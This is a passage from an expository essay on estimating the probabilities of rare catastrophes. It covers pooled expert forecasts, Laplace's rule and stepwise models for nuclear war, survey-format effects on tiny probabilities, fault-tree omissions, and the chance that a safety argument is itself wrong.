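Cooke's experts also gave a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, so a researcher can combine their whole probability distributions and take the median of the result. For 49 panels in an earlier study, Cooke gives these average errors, as multiples of the true value:

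| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Average of the experts' medians | 1,472 |
| Median of the pooled distributions, equal weights | 3.8 |
| Median of the pooled distributions, weighted by performance on test questions | 2.2 |

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of pooling distributions. The first row differs from the others both in what the researchers combined and in whether they took a mean or a median at the end. In the small example, the median of the three point forecasts is 2, which avoids most of the error without using distributions. The measure also favours methods that give low answers, because the error on this scale is at most 1 for an underestimate of a positive quantity but has no limit for an overestimate.

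Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues against any method of pooling experts' point forecasts when the errors are very heavy-tailed, and says that adding experts makes the result worse. But *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, finds that the simple average of point forecasts is surprisingly robust. The type of quantity may explain the difference, since forecasts of unfamiliar hazards can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, which is rare for sales forecasts.

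The case for pooling distributions is stronger for catastrophes, because point forecasts leave out the tail. Suppose five experts all give 10,000 as their median estimate of the deaths in a possible war. Four of them see a 1% chance of more than ten million deaths, and the fifth sees a 10% chance. The equally weighted pool gives a 2.8% chance of more than ten million deaths. That tail alone adds at least 280,000 to the expected number of deaths, which is 28 times their shared median.

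Pooling distributions still does not make the experts independent. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a method that allows for dependence, and the combined distribution is quite sensitive to how strong the dependence is. If all five experts took their tail estimates from the same model of war, any mistake in that model would carry over into the 2.8%.

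## Estimating the chance of escalation and nuclear war from a short record

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. One estimate from those 81 years puts the annual risk at about 1%, but an equally reasonable calculation gives half that. By the rule of three, the record is compatible with any annual risk up to about 3.7%. Forecasters try to narrow this range by studying the steps that could lead to nuclear war or by polling experts. These methods use more information, but they depend on judgments that nobody has been able to check.

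### Laplace's rule and other starting points

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimated the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow with what statisticians now call the rule of succession. The forecaster begins with a flat prior, which treats every annual probability p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A given p would produce n quiet years with probability (1 − p)^n, so after n quiet years the forecaster weights each value of p by that amount. The average of p is then

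∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

For n = 81 this is 1/83, or 1.2% a year. The chance of nuclear use within the next m years is m/(n + m + 1), which for twenty years is 20/102, or about 20%. A fixed risk of 1.2% a year would give 21.5%. Laplace's answer is lower because each further year without nuclear use would reduce the estimate for the next.

A flat prior isn't neutral, since it implies a 50% chance of nuclear use in the first year. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, gives more weight to annual probabilities near 0 and 1, and its estimate after n years without nuclear use is 0.5/(n + 1). The biologist J. B. S. Haldane also allowed for the possibility that the event never happens. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) shows that this makes the estimated chance of a first occurrence shrink as 1/n².

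| Prior | Next year | Next 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1.2% | 20% |
| Jeffreys | 0.6% | 10% |
| Haldane, with half the weight on "never" | 0.015% | 0.24% |

The last row is a poor forecast, because few people would give even odds that nuclear war is impossible while the weapons exist, but it is based on the same 81 years as the other rows. Even if we agree on a prior, the estimate is very uncertain. *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics* (2014) calculates error bars for Laplace's rule. For a die with unknown bias that hasn't been thrown yet, the estimate for each side is one in six, and the standard deviation is almost as large. For nuclear war, the estimate and the standard deviation are both about 1.2%.

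Laplace knew that his rule used only the count of past events. He added that someone who understood what makes the sun rise should be far more confident than the rule suggests, according to *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026). Background knowledge can also justify less confidence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of a man of 80, who by Laplace's rule has an 81/82 chance of living another year, while a child of 10 has only 11/12. After 81 years of nuclear peace, the rule gives another peaceful year almost the same probability as it gives the old man's survival.

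### Which events and which years to count

The estimate also depends on the reference class. Counting the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one nuclear war in 82 years doubles Laplace's figure to 2.4%. But Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, argue that 1945 is a poor guide because only one country had nuclear weapons and could use them without fear of nuclear retaliation. Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, dates the start of the era of nuclear deterrence to 1955. Laplace's rule gives 1.4% for the 71 years since then without a nuclear war.

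The assumption that all years are equally risky matters more than the start date. Hellman thinks the worst month of the 1962 crisis probably contained more than 10% of all the risk over 66 years, though it made up only 0.13% of the time. Suppose that almost all the danger since 1945 came from four grave crises. The useful record is then four crises survived, and the 95% upper bound on the risk in each is 53%. Laplace's rule gives one in six per crisis. At four crises in 81 years, this averages 0.8% a year, close to the earlier estimates, but the forecast for a particular year ranges from nearly zero in a calm year to 17% in a year with a crisis.

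Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compares the risk of nuclear war to Russian roulette. He writes that the world was playing about once every fifteen years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and once a year during the war. If each round carries a one-in-six chance of nuclear war, the annual risk rose from 1.1% to 17%. Even at the higher rate, there is a 58% chance of going three years without nuclear war, so doing so would be only weak evidence against his estimate.

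### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can also divide the path to nuclear war into steps, some of which have happened often enough to count:

annual chance of nuclear use = crises per year × chance of fighting in a crisis × chance of nuclear use once there is fighting

If a serious crisis occurs once a decade, 15% of crises lead to fighting, and 4% of those conflicts go nuclear, then the chance of nuclear war is 0.06% a year.

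Hellman published an early model of this kind in 2008, for a full-scale US–Russian war growing out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He estimated 0.06 triggering events a year, a third of which would become major crises. He then assumed that between 10% and 50% of such crises would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that between 10% and 50% of those uses would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying these gives a range of 0.02% to 0.5% a year. He took only the first two inputs from history, and Baum and colleagues point out that they come from just three events, including the Cuban crisis itself and a dispute over NATO missile defences. Hellman now puts the risk from all causes at around 1% a year.

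Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one takes the earlier steps into account. Baum and colleagues note that high tension raises several of the probabilities at once. Suppose that nine crises in ten are mild, with a 10% chance of fighting and, if fighting starts, a 1% chance of nuclear use. The tenth is severe, with chances of 60% and 30%. Averaged over all crises, the two chances are 15% and 3.9%, and using these averages gives the 0.06% a year above. But severe crises produce 40% of the fighting, so the chance of nuclear use once fighting starts is actually 12.6%. The true risk is therefore 0.19% a year, about three times as high.

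Dependence can also lower the risk, if fighting or nuclear use frightens leaders into being more cautious. Experts are divided on this. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 specialists and skilled forecasters met in 2024 to consider hypothetical crises set in 2029, each with 25 people already dead. They estimated the chance of moving up each of five steps, from a hundred more deaths to a nuclear attack on a US state. In about two thirds of cases, their estimates implied that a nuclear war was most likely to stop after the adversary's first use of a nuclear weapon in the region.

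The participants' final estimates for one China scenario differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the scenario ran once a second, we would expect an all-out nuclear war after about eleven seconds by one person's estimate, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. Carnegie attributes the spread to real disagreement about how escalation works. That is probably right, but multiplying the probabilities of each step magnifies the disagreement. If two people differ by a factor of ten at each of five steps, their final estimates differ by a factor of 100,000. Some participants also struggled with the idea of conditional probability.

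On average, participants thought that if an all-out war came, there was a 70–75% chance it would follow the path they each considered most likely. But for each scenario, the group named between five and eight different paths as the most likely.

Uncertainty that applies to every step needs the same care as severe crises. Suppose a forecaster thinks 10% and 1% are equally plausible chances for each of the five steps. Averaging them to 5.5% and raising that to the fifth power gives about 1 in 2 million. But if the steps are either all 10% or all 1%, the forecaster should calculate the result for each case and then average the two, which gives about 1 in 200,000.

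### False alarms

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled a war that begins when the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires in what it believes is retaliation. In the US procedure, one warning system reports a possible launch and staff investigate. If another system confirms the report, they hold a threat assessment conference. If the threat seems convincing enough, a missile attack conference follows, at which the president decides whether to launch. Barrett and colleagues multiplied the probabilities along each route to war, added the results, and repeated the calculation 10,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges.

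| Assumption | Mean annual risk | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch even in calm periods | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

No leader has ever launched on a false alarm, so Barrett and colleagues used a flat prior for that step, as Laplace did. They knew of only one alarm that had led a leader to consider launching, Russia's detection of a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. With one such case and no launch, the estimated chance of a launch next time is 1/(1 + 2), or one in three. The model is detailed about sensors and decision times, but there is almost no data behind its most important human judgment, a leader's decision whether to launch.

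Oddly, assuming fewer false alarms in the same method raises the estimated chance that each one will reach the president, because the safeguards have then passed fewer tests. Barrett and colleagues also treated most inputs as uncorrelated, and they advise giving more weight to the ranges and trends than to the exact outputs. The model seems more useful for comparing policies than for estimating the risk itself, because errors in the shared inputs partly cancel out in a comparison. In the model, the median risk falls from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries credibly keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which gives leaders more time to decide.

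### Near misses

According to Hellman, Kennedy later put the chance of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. One such crisis every 81 years would by itself add 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points to the average annual risk of war. But Kennedy made his estimate after the crisis had ended, and a war might not have been nuclear. The peaceful outcome is also weak evidence about whether he was right, because peace would have been only 1.5 times as likely with a 1% chance of war as with a one-in-three chance.

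Officials gave similarly high odds sixty years later. Carnegie cites Bob Woodward's report that in autumn 2022 US intelligence agencies estimated a 50% chance of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded its troops in Kherson. The troops withdrew that November before they could be surrounded, so nobody can score the forecast.

Hellman argues that near misses contain information that a count of wars leaves out. Before its fatal crash in July 2000, Concorde had a perfect safety record. But its tyres had failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. Studying these partial failures could have revealed the danger.

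Nuclear incidents can be hard to interpret because accounts of them conflict. In 1962, American ships dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of using it. By another, the submarine was never close to firing. Hellman suggests a 25% chance of nuclear use if the more alarming account is right, partly because one of the two officers wanted to fire, but two officers are far too few to support such an estimate.

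Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear war, but do not estimate how close each came. They note that Lewis and co-authors (2014) thought many such incidents came quite close, while Tertrais (2017) thought none had come close since 1945. Andrew Bennett points out that the known cases are a biased sample because others remain classified, though a fuller list could help set a lower bound on the risk.

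A false alarm that staff catch is also evidence that a safeguard worked. The US figures for 1977 to 1983, which Barrett and colleagues used, support both readings:

| Stage | Number of alarms |
|---|---|
| Staff investigated a possible missile launch | 999 |
| Threat assessment conference | 6 |
| Missile attack conference | None known |

The initial check stopped more than 99% of the 999 alarms, a large enough sample to test it well. Later safeguards have had few tests. The next check stopped all six alarms that reached it, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. Most of the alarms also came in ordinary periods, and in a crisis the US system required less evidence to treat an alarm as real.

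### The bias of survivors

Baum and colleagues, citing work by Ćirković and others, argue that the historical record may make nuclear war look less likely than it is. Anyone alive to study the record would find no war that had killed everyone, however dangerous the world had been.

Suppose that the annual risk of a war nobody survives is either 0.1% or 3%, and that both seemed equally plausible in 1945. Under ordinary reasoning, 81 years without such a war reduce the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 8%. The survivorship argument implies that it should stay at 50%, because any observer would have seen no such war. The average annual risk is then 1.55%, compared with 0.34% under ordinary reasoning.

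Critics answer that survival is evidence for the lower risk, because humanity was about eleven times as likely to last this long under it. Someone who survives a firing squad likewise has reason to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss. The dispute matters less for nuclear war than for extinction. Most nuclear wars would leave many people able to record them, so selection cannot explain why nobody has seen even a limited use of nuclear weapons since 1945.

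### What expert panels have estimated

In 2024, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked for the chance that by 2045 one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within five years. They also compiled earlier surveys, which defined the event differently:

| Survey and participants | Event | Median | Roughly per year |
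|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, 11 nuclear experts | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 2005, 79 security experts | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2015, 50 security experts | Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years | 5% or 6.8% | 0.2–0.3% |
| 2022 (XPT), 12 domain experts | Nuclear weapons reduce world population by at least 10% by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
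| 2022 (XPT), 88 superforecasters | Same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| 2024, 110 nuclear experts | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| 2024, 41 superforecasters | Same | 1% | 0.05% |

Williams and colleagues give both medians for the 2015 survey. On the XPT question, the experts' median forecasts were 1% for 2030 and 8% for 2100, and the superforecasters' were 0.5% and 4%.

Estimates varied widely around these medians. The middle half of the 2024 experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15% to 2.3%. The median estimate in a sample of 401 members of the US public was 10%. Carnegie reports that in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear strike on London within a month, and their answers differed by a factor of four million. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, another forecasting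 project from that year, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%.

The panels' answers are also hard to reconcile. The 2022 superforecasters gave a higher annual probability to a disaster killing at least a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people, than the 2024 superforecasters gave to one with a threshold 80 times lower. The groups were different, and the 2022 tournament began a few months after the invasion of Ukraine, which may explain some of the gap. Forecasters may also respond more to the words "nuclear catastrophe" than to the number of deaths in the question.

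Laplace's rule puts the chance of any nuclear use over about twenty years at 20%. Given that chance, the experts' 5% would follow if one use in four led to more than 10 million deaths. The superforecasters' 1% would imply one in twenty, or a lower chance of use. The experts' other answers are roughly consistent with one in four. The median expert said that a deliberate detonation by 2030 (other than a test) would multiply the risk of catastrophe by four, which would raise 5% to 20%.

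About 15% of participants said that an accidental detonation would lower their forecast, because it might frighten governments into taking more care. A conflict between Russia and the United States with over 500 deaths in a year was more concerning. The median expert gave such a conflict a 5% chance of happening before 2030 and said it would roughly triple the risk of catastrophe.

### The size of wars and the long peace

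The panels were not asked how far a disaster might exceed the threshold. Past wars give some guidance, since deaths are heavy-tailed in both Clauset's data and Cirillo and Taleb's two-thousand-year record. The main dispute is over the "long peace", the relative lack of very large wars since 1945. People who see a lasting decline in war credit the spread of trade and peaceful norms.

Clauset tested whether chance could explain the small number of large wars between 1940 and 2003. He simulated histories in which the rate of new wars and the distribution of their sizes never changed, and most contained a period at least as long and quiet as that one. His data contain 24 large wars in 181 years, an average of 8.5 per 64 years, but only five in the 64 years after 1940. By a rough calculation, a 64-year period chosen in advance would have five or fewer about 15% of the time, and the chance of finding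 such a period somewhere in a long record is higher.

Cirillo and Taleb also found no statistical support for a decline. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller similarly found no downward trend in how deadly wars become once they start. The choice of measure affects such results. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) considers both the number of deaths and deaths adjusted for world population. World population has more than tripled since 1945, so a war today counts as much smaller on the adjusted measure than a war in 1945 that killed the same number of people.

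Failing to detect a decline in large wars is weak evidence that none occurred, because such wars are too rare for the test to detect a decline easily. If the rate of large wars had halved after 1940, seeing five since then would be about twice as probable as under a constant rate. That modestly favours a decline, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because people noticed the quiet period before they tested it.

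Even a real decline in the number of large wars would not show how dangerous nuclear weapons are. Deterrence might make such wars rarer but the remaining ones far deadlier. If it halved their frequency but made the average large war ten times as deadly, expected deaths would rise fivefold. Clauset's data can't show whether this has happened, because they contain no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

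## How very small estimates are distorted by questions, omissions and faulty models

The wording of a question can change estimates of a catastrophe's probability by a factor of several hundred thousand. Incomplete lists of causes and mistaken calculations can also produce very large errors. These errors matter most when the probability is small. Overestimating by one percentage point makes little difference if the true probability is 40%, but if it is 0.01%, the estimate will be about a hundred times too high.

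### Percentages and odds in the XPT survey

Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates its questions about extinction. They answered in percentages, and their median estimates fell between those of the superforecasters and experts. The institute then asked people from the same sample again, but this time it showed them ten events with known probabilities and asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

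| Group and answer format | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, percentages | 6% | 3% |
| Public, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, "1 in X" with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's median estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause and by a factor of 600,000 for extinction caused by AI.

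The second survey changed both the answer format and the information people had, so it cannot show which of them caused the fall. The examples probably acted as anchors, numbers that shift people's answers towards them even when they are irrelevant to the question. Karger told 80,000 Hours that in follow-up work the researchers removed the least likely examples, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. Those people may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, rather than that it had that specific probability.

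The format may have mattered even without the examples. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader argued that a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low while a 1-in-1,000 chance sounds high, although the two are equal. People mostly see percentages used for things like elections and odds used for lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might therefore write 0.1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in a million when asked for odds.

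Denes-Raj and colleagues found a related effect in three experiments, in which people judged a "1 in 20" chance to be less likely than the equivalent "10 in 200" chance. But this effect would probably push the survey answers in the opposite direction. If "1 in 20" feels less likely than "5 in 100", people who answer in the 1-in-X format need to give a higher probability to express the same feeling.

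Another comment on the announcement proposed an experiment that could help settle the question. One group would see the rare examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Another group would answer in odds but see only fairly common examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

The lower answers are not clearly better. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about 1 in a million over the next century. That is fifteen times the public's second median for extinction from all causes combined, though Ord's figure also covers disasters that humanity would survive but never recover from. The ratio between the public's answers changed much less than the answers themselves. The median for all causes was 2.5 times the median for AI in the first survey and twice as large in the second. People seem to have had some idea which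 risks were greater, but hardly any idea how large they were.

By September 2024 the institute had not tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts. One of its employees, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be very large. If superforecasters' answers fell by a factor of only 1,000, their 1% would become 1 in 100,000.

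### Rounding and the end of the scale

Someone who thinks a disaster has a 1-in-10,000 chance, but has to answer in whole percentages, can write either 0%, which means the disaster is impossible, or 1%, which is a hundred times their actual estimate. Even when a form accepts decimals, people who are used to percentages may not think to go far below 1%. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction and put the chance at about 15%.

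Fine distinctions between probabilities carry information on ordinary questions. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament into broad bands like those that intelligence agencies express in words, and the forecasts became less accurate. According to a summary by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the benefit of precision did not depend on forecasters' innate skill or numeracy. But forecasters may still be unable to tell a 1 in 100,000 chance from a 1 in 10 million chance.

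Mistakes near zero also tend to be overestimates, because a probability cannot be negative. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls this an end-of-scale effect, and cites earlier research in which people overestimated rare events and avoided answers close to 0% or 100%. Suppose a hundred people all believe the risk is 0.1%, but five of them misread the question and answer 50%. The average answer is 2.6%, or 26 times what everyone believes. The median is still 0.1%, but it would rise to 1% if sixty of the hundred wrote 1% because that is the smallest number they normally use.

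The XPT's designers knew about this problem in advance. Three months before the tournament began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) said that forecasters need answer scales on which they can reliably express differences between very small probabilities. It also recommended exercises in simulated worlds, where forecasters could practise judging probabilities below 1%. The tournament nevertheless used the standard format, and Karger later said that it had "largely papered over" the question of how to ask.

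### Reference scales and familiar events

One way to help people estimate small probabilities is to show them a list of known risks in order of size and ask where the new event belongs. Karger demonstrated this by asking the 80,000 Hours interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After Karger told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that fatal allergies were probably more common than fatal lightning strikes and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. Karger's own figure was around 1 in 50,000.

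One successful guess is weak evidence for the method, and Karger said that nobody knew whether it improved forecasts on average. But the example raised the estimate, so reference scales do not always push answers down. It also helped by letting Rodriguez use what she knew about how stings compare with lightning, which has nothing to do with anchoring. Almost nobody has comparable knowledge about whether human extinction is more or less likely than a given newborn becoming president.

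Karger hopes to approach such questions gradually. Researchers can first test ways of asking about lightning deaths this year, where they know the answer. They can then ask about the chance that a random person will die from lightning in fifty years. That question also has a base rate, but new technology could make it less relevant. If a method works on the easier questions and its accuracy falls only slowly on the harder ones, researchers have some reason to trust it on questions without any base rate. In 2024 the institute was running a large experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov. In early data from a few hundred people, some ways of asking about low probabilities produced more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not know whether later data would show the same.

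*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a scale for medical specialists supplying probabilities for a model of oesophageal cancer. The scale combines numbers with phrases, and its designers added "(almost)" to the phrases at both ends to allow for very small and very large probabilities. That may be enough for most medical judgments, but for catastrophes a single label near zero has the same weakness as the lowest phrase on Kent's chart.

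Forecasters could instead choose an order of magnitude first, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and then narrow it down. Interviewers could also tell people what their answers imply. For example, someone who gives 1% to extinction from any pandemic and 0.8% to extinction from a natural one is implying that natural pandemics account for 80% of the risk. Many people would want to change one of the numbers after seeing that. However, this check finds only inconsistent answers, and a consistent set can still be a thousand times too high.

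### Fault trees and missing branches

Engineers often calculate a very small probability from larger ones instead of guessing it. A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a failure and branches down into its possible causes, then into their causes. Where any one cause is enough, the engineer adds the probabilities, which is accurate when they are small. Where several things must go wrong together, the engineer multiplies the probabilities. The stepwise models of nuclear war also multiply probabilities, but along a single path.

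Suppose a cooling system fails if both of its pumps fail or if a pipe bursts. Each pump has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, and the pipe has a 1-in-a-million chance of bursting. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of losing both is also 1 in a million, so the chance of losing the cooling system is about 1 in 500,000. But if the cables of both pumps run through one room, and there is a 1-in-10,000 chance of a fire there that disables both pumps, the total is about 1 in 9,800. An estimate that left out the fire would be too low by a factor of about 50.

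In 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were using a candle to look for air leaks when they set fire to the material around the electrical cables. The fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. An engineer listing the ways pumps and valves can break may not think to include a fire started during a leak check.

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice what a fault tree leaves out. They asked participants to imagine a hundred occasions when a car fails to start and divide them among the branches of a tree. The full tree had six named causes, such as a flat battery or a fault in the ignition system, and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Other participants saw a tree with three of the named causes removed. They should have put the cases that belonged to the missing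 branches under "all other problems".

| Tree | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|
| All six named causes | 7.8% | |
| Without starting system, ignition system and vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Without battery, fuel system and other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |

The last column adds up what participants with the full tree gave to the missing causes and to "all other problems". Participants with the shorter trees should have given that total to "all other problems", but they gave about a third of it. Car mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions, despite knowing the subject.

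Part of the shortfall may have been reasonable. Hirt and Castellan argued in 1988 that people reinterpret the branches they can see. Someone who finds no branch for the battery may count a flat battery as a fault in the starting system rather than forget it. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but it is weaker for vandalism, which does not fit naturally under any other heading.

The car experiment measured how people divide up failures, not how likely they think a failure is. But an engineer who adds up the branches of an incomplete tree will still get a total that is too low. The smaller the total, the more likely it is that a missing branch matters. Forgetting a cause with a probability of 1 in 100,000 barely changes an estimate of 1 in 100, but it makes an estimate of 1 in 10 million about a hundred times too low.

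The XPT's superforecasters do not seem to have made this mistake. Their median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens, which add up to less than half of their 1% estimate for extinction from any cause. The gap may not be deliberate, since medians from separate questions do not have to add up and 1% is a convenient round number. But if it was deliberate, the superforecasters left more than half of the total for other causes, including ones nobody had named.

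### How listing scenarios raises the total

Adding missing branches to a list can bias estimates upward. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when it was split into two. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported the same pattern in *Support Theory* (1994). When people estimated the chance that a random American death was from natural causes, their average answer was 58%. When people estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three averages added up to 73%. Naming particular causes reminds people of them and makes them easier to picture.

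In that example the longer list made the answer better, because natural causes account for more than 90% of American deaths. It would have made the answer worse if people had started too high. Likewise, when listing disaster scenarios raises the total, the new total may be more or less accurate than the old one.

Detail can make even a single scenario seem more likely. In 1982 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters at a conference to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the typical estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the combination. The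 invasion gave the second group a reason for the suspension that many in the first group had presumably not thought of.

*Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports a similar effect on mock jurors in murder cases. Jurors gave more weight to the defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence if they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

Tetlock found that specialists in international politics are vulnerable too. In a 2001 study, he and Richard Ned Lebow asked experts about the Cuban missile crisis. Those who considered, one at a time, the ways it could have turned violent judged violence to have been more likely. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reports that experts who worked through detailed scenarios for a country's future gave them probabilities that added up to well over 100%, although only one could happen. In Friedman's surveys, the probabilities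 given to statements and their opposites added up to 110%, which is a milder form of the same problem.

Rounding makes this worse for rare events. Suppose a panel considers twenty separate routes to a catastrophe, each with a true probability of 1 in 10,000, and rounds each one up to 1%. The true total is 0.2%, but the panel's estimates add up to 20%. If each route is then divided into two, the total rises to 40%, even though the panel has no new information.

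Sometimes, though, breaking an outcome into pathways makes it seem less likely. In one set of experiments, people who knew the total probability of an outcome judged it less likely when they also saw the lower probabilities of the separate pathways to it. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed those experiments and found that a small group of people with extremely low answers had produced much of the effect. They suspected that some people had misunderstood the figures. The result is therefore more relevant to presenting a risk analysis to readers than to making a forecast.

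Forecasters can look for these errors by estimating the total probability of a catastrophe separately from the probability of each cause. If the causes add up to 12% and the direct estimate is 3%, they have good reason to raise the direct estimate if the list includes a cause nobody had considered before, but not if it only divides familiar causes into smaller pieces. Describing the routes to a peaceful outcome in as much detail as the routes to disaster also helps.

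### The chance that the argument is wrong

A fault tree can include every relevant cause and still give the wrong answer if the reasoning behind it is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg analysed this error in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Their main example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth, and physicists had published calculations showing that the risk was negligible.

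Let X be the disaster and let A mean that the argument about its probability is sound. X can happen either when A is true or when A is false, and these cases do not overlap, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to both terms gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

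A safety report normally gives only P(X|A), the probability of disaster if its own reasoning is right. Suppose that this is 1 in a billion, that the argument has a 0.1% chance of being unsound, and that the risk is 1% if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The total is about 1 in 100,000, or ten thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so the total would hardly change if the physicists improved their calculation until it gave 1 in a trillion. Making the argument less likely to be wrong would be more useful.

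The correction matters only when the calculated probability is very small. If the report's estimate had been 10%, the same allowance for error would have changed it to 9.99%.

The argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in the calculation. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. The basic physics was sound, but their model wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter after one piece of software supplied figures in imperial units that another read as metric.

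To estimate how often published arguments are unsound, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions. Journals had withdrawn 596 of about 9.4 million biomedical papers published between 1950 and 2004, or about 6 in 100,000. But most flawed papers are never withdrawn. Cokol and colleagues estimated in 2007 that 10,000 to 100,000 of these papers, roughly 0.1% to 1%, should have been. Biomedical papers are an imperfect comparison, because a report on whether a machine could destroy the planet gets much more scrutiny. But a safety argument in an unfamiliar area may also need more assumptions than an ordinary paper. A 0.1% chance of a serious flaw in such a report seems a reasonable starting point, though perhaps a little low.

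A second argument for the same conclusion helps a lot if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. Physicists pointed out that cosmic rays have hit the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the collider can produce. Critics replied that anything dangerous created by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while something created in a collider might stay. The physicists then pointed to very dense stars, which should have trapped such objects but have survived.

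Suppose that two arguments each have a 0.1% chance of being unsound, and that the risk of catastrophe is 1% only if both are. If their flaws are independent, adding the second argument reduces the chance of a catastrophe that the arguments wrongly ruled out from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million. If there is also a 1-in-10,000 chance that both rely on the same mistaken piece of physics, that chance falls only to about 1 in a million.

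### The Space Shuttle estimates

The American Space Shuttle eventually flew often enough to show which estimates of its risk were badly wrong. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. He found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight at between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the lower ones. Feynman noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

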